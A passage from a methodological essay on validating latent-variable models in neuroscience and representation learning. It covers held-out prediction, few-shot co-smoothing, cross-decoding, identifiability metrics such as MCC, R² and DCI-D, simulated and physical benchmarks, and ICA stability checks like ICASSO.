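Co-smoothing relies on the assumption that the hidden variables affecting the missing neurons also affect the neurons given to the model. Pei and colleagues find this plausible because such information is usually spread across many cells in a neural population. If so, a model can't score well unless its hidden states contain the information needed to predict the missing neurons. But it can still score well if its hidden states also contain other information.

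Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested this with hidden Markov models, the type of model used for the resting and foraging animal. They built a "teacher" that cycles through four states, with occasional random departures, and used it to generate 2,000 training trials. They then trained 400 "students", each with 4 to 15 states, on these trials. All the students had high co-smoothing scores, and the larger ones tended to score slightly higher.

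Dabholkar and Barak next tested how well they could recover the teacher's states from each student's states, and the reverse. They could recover the teacher's states from all the students with little variation, and did so better from students with better co-smoothing scores. Recovering a student's states from the teacher's was easy for some students and hard for others, and the co-smoothing score barely predicted which. A good score therefore meant that the model contained the true states, possibly mixed with states that had no counterpart in the teacher.

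One of the worst students had eight states. It contained the four-state cycle, but many trials started on a separate branch outside the cycle, and some left the cycle later. The extra states gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as true states did, so they did not make the predictions worse. Similarly, in the animal example, splitting foraging into two states with the same probability of movement does not make the predictions worse. A neuroscientist looking at this student's diagram might have described an initial phase that the teacher never had.

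### Making surplus states costly

Dabholkar and Barak's remedy, few-shot co-smoothing, keeps the prediction task but penalizes extra states. After training, they freeze the part of the model that infers the hidden states, then use only a few trials, k of them, to estimate how the firing of each neuron they had set aside depends on those states. They score the predictions for these neurons on new trials. If a model has split one true state into several, it spreads the same few trials over more estimates, so each estimate is less accurate.

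Dabholkar and Barak work this out for a simple case in which the teacher stays in the same state for two time steps and a neuron fires with probability B at each step. Two students each have two states. The good student gives both states equal weight at both steps. The bad student uses one state for the first step and the other for the second, although the teacher's state does not change.

Suppose the neuron fires C₁ times at the first step and C₂ times at the second, over k trials. The good student estimates B as (C₁ + C₂)/(2k) at both steps, while the bad student estimates it as C₁/k at the first step and C₂/k at the second. All these estimates are right on average, but the bad student's have a variance of B(1 − B)/k, twice the good student's. An error of size e in an estimated probability lowers the expected log-likelihood by about e²/(2B(1 − B)), so the expected loss over the two steps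 is about 1/(2k) for the good student and 1/k for the bad one.

With six trials, these losses are 0.083 and 0.167. With 600 trials, they are 0.0008 and 0.0017, and the difference would be hard to detect. This also explains why ordinary co-smoothing, which uses all the training data, gave the two kinds of student almost the same score.

Dabholkar and Barak used six trials to compute few-shot scores for the students whose ordinary co-smoothing scores were close to the teacher's. Among these, students with better few-shot scores had states that the teacher's states explained more fully. Making ordinary co-smoothing harder by giving the models fewer neurons to work from did not separate good students from bad ones. The few-shot result also held when the teacher and students were linear Gaussian state-space models.

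### Models as judges of one another

Real recordings have no teacher model with known states to check against, so Dabholkar and Barak compare the trained models with one another, a method they call cross-decoding. If every model with a good co-smoothing score contains the true states plus some unnecessary ones of its own, the model with the fewest unnecessary states should be the easiest to predict from the others.

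Suppose the true hidden state is a single quantity s. Model A contains only s, model B contains s and an irrelevant quantity u, and model C contains s and a different irrelevant quantity v. Assume s, u and v are independent and have equal variance. The table shows the share of each model's variance that a linear regression on another model's hidden states does not explain.

| Predicted from | Model A | Model B | Model C |
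|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 0% | – | 50% |
| Model C | 0% | 50% | – |
| Average | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Model A has the lowest average, so cross-decoding picks it correctly. This depends on first removing the models that predict badly, because a model whose hidden state never changed would be easy to predict from any other, and cross-decoding would pick it instead.

Dabholkar and Barak trained 200 models of one type of neural network and 120 of another on recordings from a monkey reaching through a virtual maze, and kept those with the best co-smoothing scores. Among these, the models with better few-shot scores, now with k = 128, were also easier to predict from the others. Co-smoothing scores were not related to how easy a model was to predict. For example, two models with almost identical co-smoothing scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643, were the easiest and the hardest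 of their type to predict. In the simulations with a teacher, cross-decoding followed the distance from the truth even more closely than the few-shot score did.

They state several limits. The results on real neurons come from one data set, and the few-shot test reused neurons that the models had seen in training. The value of k has to be found by trial for each data set, because very small values give noisy scores and large ones no longer separate the models. In a version of their analysis with linear regression, the penalty on surplus dimensions disappears once there are more trials than dimensions. They also chose k and another setting so that the scores would differ between models, which makes the real-data result less convincing than one with settings fixed in advance. Cross-decoding requires training many models, and its result depends on which models are in the group. If most of them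 shared an unnecessary feature, that feature would look more necessary than it is.

Both tests are designed to detect additions to the true states rather than a wrong choice of coordinates. The four versions of the mood diary are linear transformations of one another, so a regression predicts each one perfectly from any other, and cross-decoding would rank them equally.

### What held-out prediction can do

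Held-out prediction is a good way to identify poor models. In the benchmark's recordings from a part of the frontal cortex, three simple methods scored about 0.12 bits per spike, and two neural networks scored 0.16 and 0.18. One of the simple methods just smooths each neuron's spikes over time, so the other two had found no useful structure beyond what smoothing captures, and a neuroscientist would have little reason to interpret their hidden states.

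The way researchers hold data back affects how much a good score means. A model that infers the hidden states from a whole recording can reproduce that recording well even when its rule for moving from one state to the next is wrong. Tolle and colleagues therefore also use rollouts, in which the model receives only the starting state and predicts the rest of the trial from its own dynamics. Rollouts rule out some models that pass the easier test, but two equivalent models still give identical rollouts.

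Prediction can also help choose the number of factors, since a model with too few usually predicts worse. In the nerve cell simulation, Zang and colleagues compared the error of 20-millisecond rollouts across several numbers of hidden states. Three was the smallest number that gave about the same error for every random seed, which matches the cell's three gates. Prediction is less useful for detecting too many factors. Dabholkar and Barak's larger students tended to have better co-smoothing scores, although the teacher had only four states.

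Extra flexibility can also improve a model's predictions while making the model harder to understand. *An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex* compared models in which the dynamics could switch between several regimes. More complex models predicted held-out neural activity better, but they explained the animals' behavior no better and revealed less structure. Many of the most flexible model's switches had no obvious explanation.

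The 2025 study of the premotor cortex used held-out likelihood to test the model's predictions, and it used consistency between halves of the data to choose among landscapes. The model predicted single trials better than the average firing rate for the monkey's choice did. Most of the selected landscapes had a single hill, which separated the starting point from the wrong choice.

### When only the predictions matter

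One reply is that many people never interpret the factors, so the ambiguity does them no harm. Pei and colleagues take a similar position for their benchmark. They write that different assumptions can lead to models that all seem correct, so they score only the predictions and leave the form of the hidden states open, which lets them compare very different models. Scoring predictions is enough for some uses. A company that wants to translate brain activity into the movement of a robotic arm can choose the model that decodes hand movements best and ignore what its coordinates mean. The same is true of a clinic that uses the mood diary only to forecast next week's ratings.

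The reply is right for these uses, but people rarely fit latent-variable models for predictions alone. Pei and colleagues call measures of interpretability an important direction for future work, because scientific progress with these models depends on it. Users of other methods face the same problem. Researchers often rank sparse autoencoders by how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct a language model's activations. People's judgments of topic models, which sort words into themes, can disagree with held-out likelihood.

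The reply also applies only to predictions about data produced in the same way as the researcher's existing data. If the clinic wants to predict the effect of the drug that sets the patient's fast state to zero, the four versions of the diary no longer give the same prediction, and no score on the existing diary can help the clinic choose between them.

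## Can simulated data with known factors settle the matter?

Nobody has measured the hidden states behind the mood diary, but in a simulation the researcher creates the hidden states and so knows them. In the standard test, the researcher draws values for the true factors, passes them through a mixing function to produce data, fits a model to the data alone, and scores how closely the learned factors match the true ones.

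This test can detect errors that held-out prediction can't. For example, after the twist of 90° per unit of distance from the origin, each new factor has a correlation of only 0.54 with the true factor it resembles most.

### Three ways to score a match

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The researcher correlates every learned factor with every true one and ignores the signs. They then pair the factors one to one in whichever way gives the highest total, and average over the pairs. With d true factors zᵢ and d learned factors ẑᵢ, this is

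MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

The pairing step is necessary because the order of learned factors is arbitrary. MCC is 1 if the learned factors differ from the true ones only in order, sign and scale. A version that uses rank correlation is also 1 when each learned factor is an increasing or decreasing function of its paired true factor.

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts each true factor from all the learned ones together. Its R² is the share of variance it explains, averaged over the true factors. This is a less strict measure because it equals 1 whenever the learned factors are an invertible linear mixing of the true ones.

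DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and researchers mostly report its disentanglement part, DCI-D. They also train a probe for this metric, but they record how important each learned factor is for predicting each true one. If a learned factor's importance splits into shares p₁ to p_d across the d true factors, its score is 1 − H(p)/log d, where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. With two true factors, shares of 100% and 0% score 1, shares of 80% and 20% score 0.28, and equal shares score 0. DCI-D is the average of these scores, with more weight on the learned factors that matter more for prediction. It is 1 if each learned factor helps predict only one true factor, even if several learned factors predict the same one. With a nonlinear probe, it can also be 1 when the learned factors are distorted versions of the true ones.

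The table shows these measures for verbal ability z₁ and numerical ability z₂, each with variance 1. For DCI-D, the importances are the sizes of the linear probe's weights.

| Learned factors | Correlation of z₁ and z₂ | MCC | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10z₂; −z₁ | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + 0.2z₂; 0.2z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.35 |
| z₁ + 0.8z₂; 0.8z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.01 |
| z₁ + 0.8z₂; 0.8z₁ + z₂ | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.01 |
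| Both abilities, twisted | 0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The scales are hard to compare. Two uncorrelated factors never get an MCC below 0.71 after a rotation, even at 45°, where they are most mixed, while four factors can drop to 0.5. The twist has a better DCI-D than the heavy linear mixture, although a regression could fully recover the factors from the mixture. This is because DCI-D measures only how concentrated the importances are, and the separate informativeness score measures the probe's accuracy.

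Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and on causal representation learning, which looks for hidden variables that influence one another. The main measure was MCC in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two.

### Correlated factors raise the score

In the third and fourth rows of the table, the learned factors are the same mixtures of the two abilities, but MCC rises from 0.78 to 0.98. Joshi and colleagues derive the formula behind this. If the mixtures are z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, and the true factors have correlation ρ, each learned factor's correlation with its partner is

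(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.8, this is 1/√1.64 = 0.78 when ρ = 0 and 1.72/√3.08 = 0.98 when ρ = 0.9. If pupils who are good at one subject are nearly always good at the other, a blend of the two abilities closely resembles either one. As ρ approaches 1, so does MCC, whatever the mixing. An MCC of 0.98 could therefore come from an almost clean separation of uncorrelated abilities (ε = 0.2) or from a nearly even blend of correlated ones.

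Because these pupils' verbal and numerical abilities go together, the blend does little harm in a description of them, but it can mislead when only one ability changes. If a course raises everyone's verbal ability by one unit and leaves numerical ability alone, the first learned factor rises by 1 and the second by 0.8, so a researcher would conclude that the course had improved both abilities.

R² can mislead in a similar way when the probe uses one learned factor at a time. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a true factor that influences another, z₂ = a·z₁ + e. A learned factor that copies z₁ and has no other information about z₂ will still predict z₂ well if the noise e is small. If a = 1, z₁ has variance 1 and e has variance 0.25, R² for z₂ is 0.8. They conclude that R² is "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability".

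Yao and colleagues simulated data with three hidden variables and trained a model to isolate one of them. The well-trained model's R² was 0.998 for that variable, and 0.75 and 0.80 for the two it was supposed to leave out. When they deliberately mixed those two variables into the model's output, the R² values for the two fell to 0.54 and 0.66. Anyone who judged the model by how poorly it predicted the unwanted variables would therefore have preferred the version that contained them.

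Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a learned factor is still related to each true factor when the other true factors are held fixed, and counts the results that differ from the theory's predictions. The good model averaged 0.12 mismatches out of three, and the spoiled one averaged 2.00. T-MEX depends on the statistical test it uses, and Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX fails in some of their own checks.

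### Scoring encoders that nobody trained

When a trained model gets an odd score, the fault may lie with the measure or with the training. Joshi and colleagues removed the training. They calculated the learned factors directly from the true ones with formulas of their choice, usually with five true factors and 1,000 samples, so they knew in advance what each score ought to be. They wanted a measure to have four properties:

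1. It does not change when only the correlation between the true factors changes.
2. It falls when the encoder loses a factor, unless the remaining factors already determine the lost one.
3. It does not change when the encoder has more learned dimensions than there are true factors but recovers them equally well.
4. It is close to zero for an encoder whose output is random.

No measure had all four. MCC fails the first, as the formula shows. DCI-D separates clean factors from mixed ones better when the factors are correlated, but it falls almost to zero with even moderate mixing, so a linear mixture is hard to tell from a useless encoder.

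MCC does not fall when an encoder loses factors. An encoder that keeps only one of ten independent factors gets an MCC of 1, because the average covers only the matched pairs. Its R² falls to about 0.1, the share of factors kept. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI-D also tends to 1 with enough data, since a lost factor has no importance and therefore no weight, although in one of their experiments the score fell steadily as factors were lost.

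An encoder can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it recovers determine the missing one. In their example, sensors in a circuit respond to temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current determine the other two, and an encoder that recovers them has kept everything. R² correctly treats an omission as harmless when the missing factor is a function of a single other factor. When the missing factor depends jointly on two others, as voltage does, R² treats the omission as a loss. MCC stays at 1 in this case too, but it does so whatever is missing, so no measure they tried could distinguish a harmless omission of this kind from a harmful one.

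Extra dimensions, which sparse autoencoders have in large numbers, can lower MCC and raise DCI-D. Suppose an encoder records an angle as its sine and cosine. Both are needed to determine the angle, but MCC can match the angle with only one of them. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of dimensions encoding each factor from two to ten, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although the factors remained fully recoverable. For an encoder in which every dimension was a linear mixture of all the factors, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though the factors were just as mixed.

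MCC can be high even for pure noise. Random numbers had an MCC of 0.83 when the number of learned dimensions equaled the number of true factors and was half the number of samples. In a small sample, unrelated variables are correlated by chance, typically by about 1/√n for n samples, and the matching step picks out the largest of these correlations. R² stayed near zero for noise because Joshi and colleagues fitted the probe on 80% of the samples and scored it on the rest, where a chance fit doesn't help.

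### What to do about the scores

Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to compute every measure on a random encoder with the same numbers of samples, learned dimensions and true factors, and to report the result next to the real score. They also consider MCC unreliable when the number of learned dimensions is more than a tenth of the number of samples.

A random-encoder baseline is a better safeguard than a fixed limit on the ratio of dimensions to samples, because it measures the chance level directly. By the paper's own approximation, the chance level of MCC with m learned dimensions and n samples is about √(2 log(m)/n), which depends mostly on the number of samples. Ten dimensions and 20 samples give 0.48, though the measured value was 0.83, which the paper attributes partly to the small samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 samples, the ratio is still one half, but the approximation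 gives only about 0.05. A fixed limit is therefore too strict for large experiments.

When the true factors are correlated, Joshi and colleagues recommend R². It avoids the false alarms of DCI-D and the inflated scores of MCC, but only because it is a less demanding test. In the table, R² is 1 for both clean and heavily mixed factors. This makes it the right measure for a method meant to recover the factors up to linear mixing, but a researcher who wants to interpret single factors needs another measure too. When there are more learned dimensions than true factors, they recommend using several measures and comparing the scores with those of an encoder that has no extra dimensions.

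### What a good score shows

If a method scores high and the random baseline scores low, the simulation shows that the method can find the right factors with a finite sample and an ordinary training run. This is useful because identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. But it is evidence only about data that satisfy the simulation's assumptions. ICA might recover two independent, uniformly distributed abilities perfectly from simulated marks, but that is not evidence that real pupils' abilities are independent.

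Researchers usually design the simulations that test their own methods. Li and colleagues did so in a recent paper, *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, whose method allows parts of a chest X-ray to remain related among patients in the same state of health. They used two simulated data sets, one built for their exact theorem and scored by MCC, and the other built for their approximate theorem and scored by R². Their method did best on both. A rival method that assumes the parts are unrelated did much worse on the first, where that assumption was false. The comparison shows that a false assumption can make a method perform worse, but not whether real X-rays violate the assumption in the same way or to the same degree.

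Small design choices in a simulation can change which method performs best. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in causal machine learning, which estimates the effects of actions and has the same shortage of known answers. They cite an experiment in which other researchers changed only the outcome formula in a standard benchmark, and the ranking of the methods shifted significantly. They argue that simulations are necessary but not sufficient, since a simulation can contain only features that its designers know how to model.

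A method can also score well by luck when the model is non-identifiable. Poinsot and colleagues trained a leading method on data from two causal models that have the same observed distribution but disagree about what would have happened under different circumstances. The method nearly always learned the same one, so its error was large whenever the other was true. Someone who had simulated data only from the favoured model would have concluded that the method worked.

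The same could happen with the mood diary. An algorithm that always returns two separate states would score perfectly on data simulated from separate states and badly on data simulated from a fast state that lowers mood, although the ratings would have the same distribution in both cases. A fair test therefore simulates data from several equivalent models and reports the worst score. Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that every method that uses only the data will fail such a test if the model is unrestricted.

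### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A researcher can learn more by simulating data that violate the method's assumptions. Poinsot and colleagues suggest starting with a simple simulation and adding one complication at a time, such as a hidden common cause, a small sample or outliers, to see which one makes the results worse.

One simulation study tested a method that assumes the functions generating the data are smooth and invertible. The researchers broke this assumption by passing the noise through a sine function or a function made of straight segments, and the errors did not rise significantly. They warn against concluding that the assumption is unimportant, because the rest of the simulation was simple and may have suited the method. A test like this shows which violations a method can tolerate, at the sizes tested. It can also show which assumption is most worth checking in real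 data, but many assumptions about hidden factors can't be checked there.

### More realistic simulations

Another approach is to make the simulation resemble the real system. Neuroscientists have often tested their models on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behavior. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* that, unlike brain circuits, such systems receive little outside input and don't perform a task. They trained artificial networks to perform tasks, such as remembering a signal or moving a simulated arm, and generated spikes from the networks' activity. They knew the true hidden states because they had full access to the networks.

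In one task, a network remembered a stimulus through the timing of an internal oscillation. As Versteeg and colleagues gave the fitted models more hidden dimensions, the models explained more of the variance in the true firing rates (0.77, up from 0.68), but the true states explained less of the variance in the learned states (0.92, down from 0.97). The second score is computed by predicting the learned states from the true ones, as Dabholkar and Barak did with their students and teacher, so it falls when a model contains features that the true system lacks. Although the drop was small, the learned states wrongly suggested that the network stored the memory in average firing rates. A researcher who chose models by the accuracy of their firing rates would have picked the more misleading ones.

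Realistic simulations can also make a bad model look good. In the arm task, even a linear model that had failed on simpler tasks seemed to recover the hidden states. Versteeg and colleagues had given it the true inputs, including the position of the hand, and much of the structure in the states could come directly from those inputs.

They sensibly recommend choosing simulations whose properties match the real recordings, but a researcher can compare only measurable properties, such as the number of neurons and their firing rates. As they acknowledge, many different hidden systems could produce the same recordings, and the choice of which one to simulate can strongly affect which fitted model does best.

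Building the simulation from real data does not avoid this problem. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, which fits a model to real data and then generates new data with known effects. RealCause had reproduced a true effect of 4.02 with an error of 0.17 on one version of a standard data set, but over 100 versions the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. A simulation built from a fitted latent-variable model has a further weakness, because its "true" factors are one of many sets that fit the real data equally well.

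### A physical system with known factors

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, replaced the simulated mixing with a real one. They used a tunnel with a colored light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters in between. The five true factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. All five were recoverable in principle, since a network trained with their true values as labels could predict them from new images.

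One method had an MCC of 0.29 on 60,000 real images. Gamella and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate the camera and ran the method on the network's images of the same settings, and the MCC rose to 0.89. The settings influenced one another, so correlation may have raised this score a little. The two sets of images look very similar. The main difference is that only the real images contain noise, from flickering light in the tunnel and camera errors, and the method's implementation assumed noise-free mixing.

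Two other methods mostly failed on the artificial images as well as the real ones, so noise can't be the whole explanation for their failures. Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training or too little data. They had first rerun the methods on simulated data like those in the original papers, to check that their code worked. Good results on one simulation therefore did not carry over even to a second, fairly simple one.

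Gamella and colleagues write that "only a negative result is truly informative" in their test, since a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. The tunnel also tests only the assumptions about mixing, because the researchers chose how the five settings varied and influenced one another and could make the settings satisfy each method's assumptions about them. Nobody can do this for the abilities of real pupils or the states of a real brain.

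## Does agreement between repeated fits show that the factors are real?

The designers of the light tunnel could score a method because they had set the lights and filters themselves. Researchers with exam marks or brain recordings don't know the true factors, but they can fit the same model several times and compare the resulting factors. A factor that turns up in every fit may still not be real.

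Many researchers don't even check whether repeated fits agree. Hyvärinen complains that they often report independent components from scientific data with no validation, which seems to him "against the basic principles of scientific publication".

### Two reasons why fits disagree

Most ICA algorithms start from a random point and improve the solution in small steps. They can stop at a local optimum, which is better than any similar solution but not the best overall, so another random start may give a different result. In *Icasso*, Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguish two kinds of reliability. A component is algorithmically reliable if the algorithm finds it from different starts on the same data, and statistically reliable if it would also appear in another sample from the same source.

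A method can agree with itself across repeated fits to the same data but not across samples. For example, principal component analysis gives the same components every time it is run on the same data, but the components found in thirty pupils' marks may differ from those found in the marks of another thirty.

Runs on the same data may disagree because the search was poor. Some runs then reach worse values of the quantity the algorithm optimizes, and the analyst can discard them. But Himberg and Hyvärinen note that several optima may be equally good, since real data never follow the ICA model exactly. For example, if two sources are jointly spread evenly over a disc, every rotation of them fits equally well, so a better search would not help.

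### How ICASSO measures agreement

Himberg and Hyvärinen's software, ICASSO, compares the components from many runs as follows:

1. Run ICA many times, changing the random start, the sample of data, or both.
2. Pool the components from all runs. Fifteen runs with 20 components each give 300.
3. Compute the correlation between every pair of components, ignoring the sign because ICA leaves it open.
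4. Group similar components into clusters. A sensible number to start with is the number of components per run.
5. Score each cluster with the quality index I_q, the average similarity between its members minus their average similarity to all other components.

I_q is 1 if every run returns the same component and that component is uncorrelated with all the others. Suppose an analyst runs ICA ten times on the exam marks, and some runs return the two true abilities while the others return 45° mixtures of them, which have a correlation of 0.71 with each ability.

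| Runs returning the abilities | Runs returning the mixtures | Similarity within a cluster | Similarity to the other cluster | I_q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Smart, Yttredahl and colleagues (2021) mention in *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* that earlier brain-imaging studies counted components with I_q above 0.8 as reliable. In this example, a cluster passes that threshold even if one run in ten returns different factors. It would also pass, with the same I_q of 0.82, if nine runs returned the mixtures and only one returned the abilities.

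Himberg and Hyvärinen tried ICASSO on a two-minute recording of the magnetic signals around a person's head, in which earlier studies had identified several sources. The tightest clusters included eye movements, the heartbeat, the muscles used in biting and a digital watch. These are real sources, though not brain processes, so stability did pick out real sources here. The fourth-ranked component was just as stable and stayed in the top four whenever they repeated the analysis, but they knew of no physiological explanation for it. The biting components became less reliable when they used a different measure of non-Gaussianity, so a component's stability can depend on how the analyst fits the model.

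### Resampling and splitting the data

Bootstrap resampling can show whether a component depends on a few unusual cases, which random restarts can't do because they reuse the same data. Each bootstrap sample is a new data set of the same size, made by drawing cases at random from the original with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Liu and colleagues used restarts to check whether their algorithm converged, and bootstrap samples to decide which components to interpret first. Half of their runs extracted the components one at a time and half extracted them all together, which makes agreement a little more informative because it also has to hold across two ways of fitting.

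Two bootstrap samples still share about 40% of the original cases. A split-half check, like Genkin and Engel's comparison of landscapes, avoids this overlap by fitting the model to each half of the data separately. In *Measuring auditory cortical responses in Tursiops truncatus*, Schalles, Houser and colleagues (2021) used this check on a dolphin's brain responses to tones because there were few published data to validate the components against.

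Other researchers use split halves to choose the number of components. *Rhythmic Components in Extracranial Brain Signals* compares odd-numbered with even-numbered trials and adds components until the two halves begin to differ. This gives the number of reliable components, which need not be the true number. *The human vestibular cortex* splits the participants at random 50 times and chooses the number of components, between 1 and 60, that is most reproducible.

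Comparing fits to odd and even trials does not detect an error that both halves share. A badly placed electrode, for example, distorts a person's odd and even trials alike. Splitting the data by participant would reveal this error, but not one from the scanner or the preprocessing.

### The same component in different people

Similarity cutoffs such as 0.8 are conventions. In *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) instead calculate how similar components would be by chance. They run ICA separately on each person's brain scans, or on each session if there is only one person, and correlate every component map from one person or session with every map from another.

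Their null hypothesis is that the maps of different people resemble one another only by chance, either because the people's brain networks are unrelated or because ICA failed. They model a failed ICA as one that whitened the data correctly but then returned a completely random rotation. Under this hypothesis, the squared correlation between two maps approximately follows a beta distribution with mean 1/ñ. The analyst estimates ñ, the effective dimension, from the data. It is larger when the maps have less spatial structure, and it is typically in the hundreds. If it is 200, the correlation between unrelated maps is typically about 0.07 in absolute value.

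Comparing 48 components from each of ten people gives 103,680 correlations between maps from different people, so some will be large by chance. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar set a strict threshold for starting a group of matching components, to keep the probability of even one false group below a chosen level, such as 5%. With ñ = 200, two maps would need a correlation of about 0.35 to start a group. Such maps share only 12% of their variance, so a statistically significant match need not be close. The threshold for adding other people's components to an existing group is more lenient, but it is set so that only a small share of the added components should be false.

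The test outputs a list of groups of components. Hyvärinen explains that, with four people, the row 5, 3, 4, 0 means that the first person's fifth component, the second's third and the third's fourth belong together, and the 0 means that the fourth person has no match.

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar applied the test to ten people who had rested in a scanner for ten minutes. At the 5% level, with every pair in a group required to match, it found 36 groups containing 149 of the 480 components. Some groups resembled known brain networks, such as the auditory areas, but components rarely appeared in more than half of the people. This may be because brains differ or, as Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suggest, because each ICA run returns only some of the components it could have found. They also cite work in which the default-mode network, a set of brain areas active at rest, was a single component when the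 data had 10 dimensions and as many as four when they had 50. A component may therefore be real even if it does not recur.

If the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, the maps have something in common, but that may not be brain activity. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar point out that the test does not distinguish brain activity from artifacts, which sometimes form consistent groups too.

### Algorithms that agree with themselves

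Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, ran nine algorithms on brain scans from two people. One received electrical stimulation of the lower back, and the other moved a foot or imagined moving it. For the four algorithms whose results vary with the random start, they used ICASSO with between 10 and 100 repetitions. The table shows each algorithm's best median I_q and the median correlation between its maps and the best-matching maps from Infomax, a widely used ICA algorithm.

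| Algorithm | Median I_q (stimulation; movement) | Median correlation with Infomax (stimulation; movement) |
|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 0.984; 0.995 | – |
| FastICA | 0.952; 0.990 | 0.997; 0.999 |
| COMBI | 0.919; 0.976 | 0.991; 0.991 |
| EVD | 0.967; 0.924 | 0.518; 0.624 |
| JADE | Same result every run | 0.956; 0.942 |
| AMUSE | Same result every run | 0.708; 0.801 |

EVD easily passes the 0.8 cutoff, but its maps are quite different from those of Infomax, so at least one of the two sets of maps must be wrong. More runs would not reveal this, since the number of runs made no significant difference to any algorithm's I_q. AMUSE gives identical results on every run, and they do not match Infomax's well either.

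Wei and colleagues conclude that Infomax is the most reliable of the nine algorithms. Their data support this for two people, if "reliable" means repeatable. But they compared the other algorithms with Infomax, not with the true sources, so the correlations don't show which is most accurate.

The near-perfect match between Infomax and FastICA is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both search for non-Gaussian components. Daubechies and colleagues claimed that the two algorithms select sparse components, which are close to zero almost everywhere, rather than independent ones. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) reply in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the experiments behind this claim do not prove it. But if the claim were true, both algorithms would tend to make the same mistake, and comparing them could not reveal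 it. A match between Infomax and AMUSE would be better evidence, because AMUSE relies on autocorrelation instead of non-Gaussianity.

Preprocessing can also change stable components. Smart and colleagues studied a brain receptor linked to stress in 10 patients with depression and 13 healthy people. They first averaged the scans within each of 49 brain regions and extracted three components, one of which had a correlation of −0.85 with the severity of patients' symptoms. They then extracted three components from the individual voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. All three of these had an I_q above 0.95 over 20 random starts.

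The voxel-level component that resembled the symptom-related one correlated with it at only 0.28 across the regions, and its correlation with symptom severity (−0.59) was not statistically significant. Smart and colleagues take the 0.28 as a sign that both analyses found similar patterns, but this seems generous, since the two components share only 8% of their variance. The high I_q values show only that ICA gave repeatable results on one version of these 23 people's scans.

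### A stable wrong answer

A stable method can get the factors wrong. Suppose numerical ability and reading are independent and uniformly distributed, 1,000 pupils sit two exams without noise, and an analyst applies varimax to the whitened marks. As before, varimax chooses the 45° rotation for uniform factors.

With two factors, this criterion has only one best angle, apart from swapping the factors or changing their signs, so a sound search finds it from every starting point. The angle would vary by only about 0.8° between samples of 1,000 pupils and 1.2° between samples of 500. The analyst's factors would therefore pass ICASSO, the bootstrap and a split-half check with nearly perfect scores, yet each factor has a correlation of 0.71 with both abilities. An analyst who instead looked for the rotation with the lowest kurtosis would find the true abilities with the same stability.

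The value of agreement as evidence depends on how often false factors also recur. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidate factors are real and that 27 of these recur in repeated fits. If only 7 of the 70 false factors recur, 79% of the recurring factors are real. If a shared bias makes 42 of the false factors recur, only 39% are. Researchers seldom know how often false factors recur, because they would need to know which factors are false.

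Disagreement between fits is easier to interpret than agreement, because a factor that fails to recur is probably false in both cases. In the first case, 3 of the 66 factors that don't recur are real, and in the second, 3 of 31 are. This conclusion depends on real factors usually recurring, which may not hold for weak or nearly Gaussian factors in small samples.

### Why separately trained networks can agree

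Neural networks trained separately often learn similar representations, although the models are flexible enough to allow many different ones. Nelson and colleagues give an explanation that assumes little about how the data arose. Their main theorem requires all the best fits to produce the same output for every input, as happens when every network learns the same average output, which minimizes squared error. It also requires the decoder to nearly preserve small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L.

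Suppose two autoencoders meet both conditions. We can map each point in the first latent space to the matching point in the second by applying the first decoder and then inverting the second. Both steps nearly preserve small distances, so the combined map does too. A map that preserves distances exactly is a rigid transformation (a rotation or reflection plus a shift), so the two representations must nearly match after a rigid transformation.

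The mismatch is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This expression is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so reducing the distortion tenfold only cuts the bound to about a third.

The distance condition excludes the twist of 90° per unit. If the original decoder preserves distances exactly, the twisted one changes some small distances by a factor of 2.1 at one unit from the origin and 3.4 at two units. With a limit of 10% distortion and points up to three units from the origin, the condition allows only twists of less than about 3.6° per unit.

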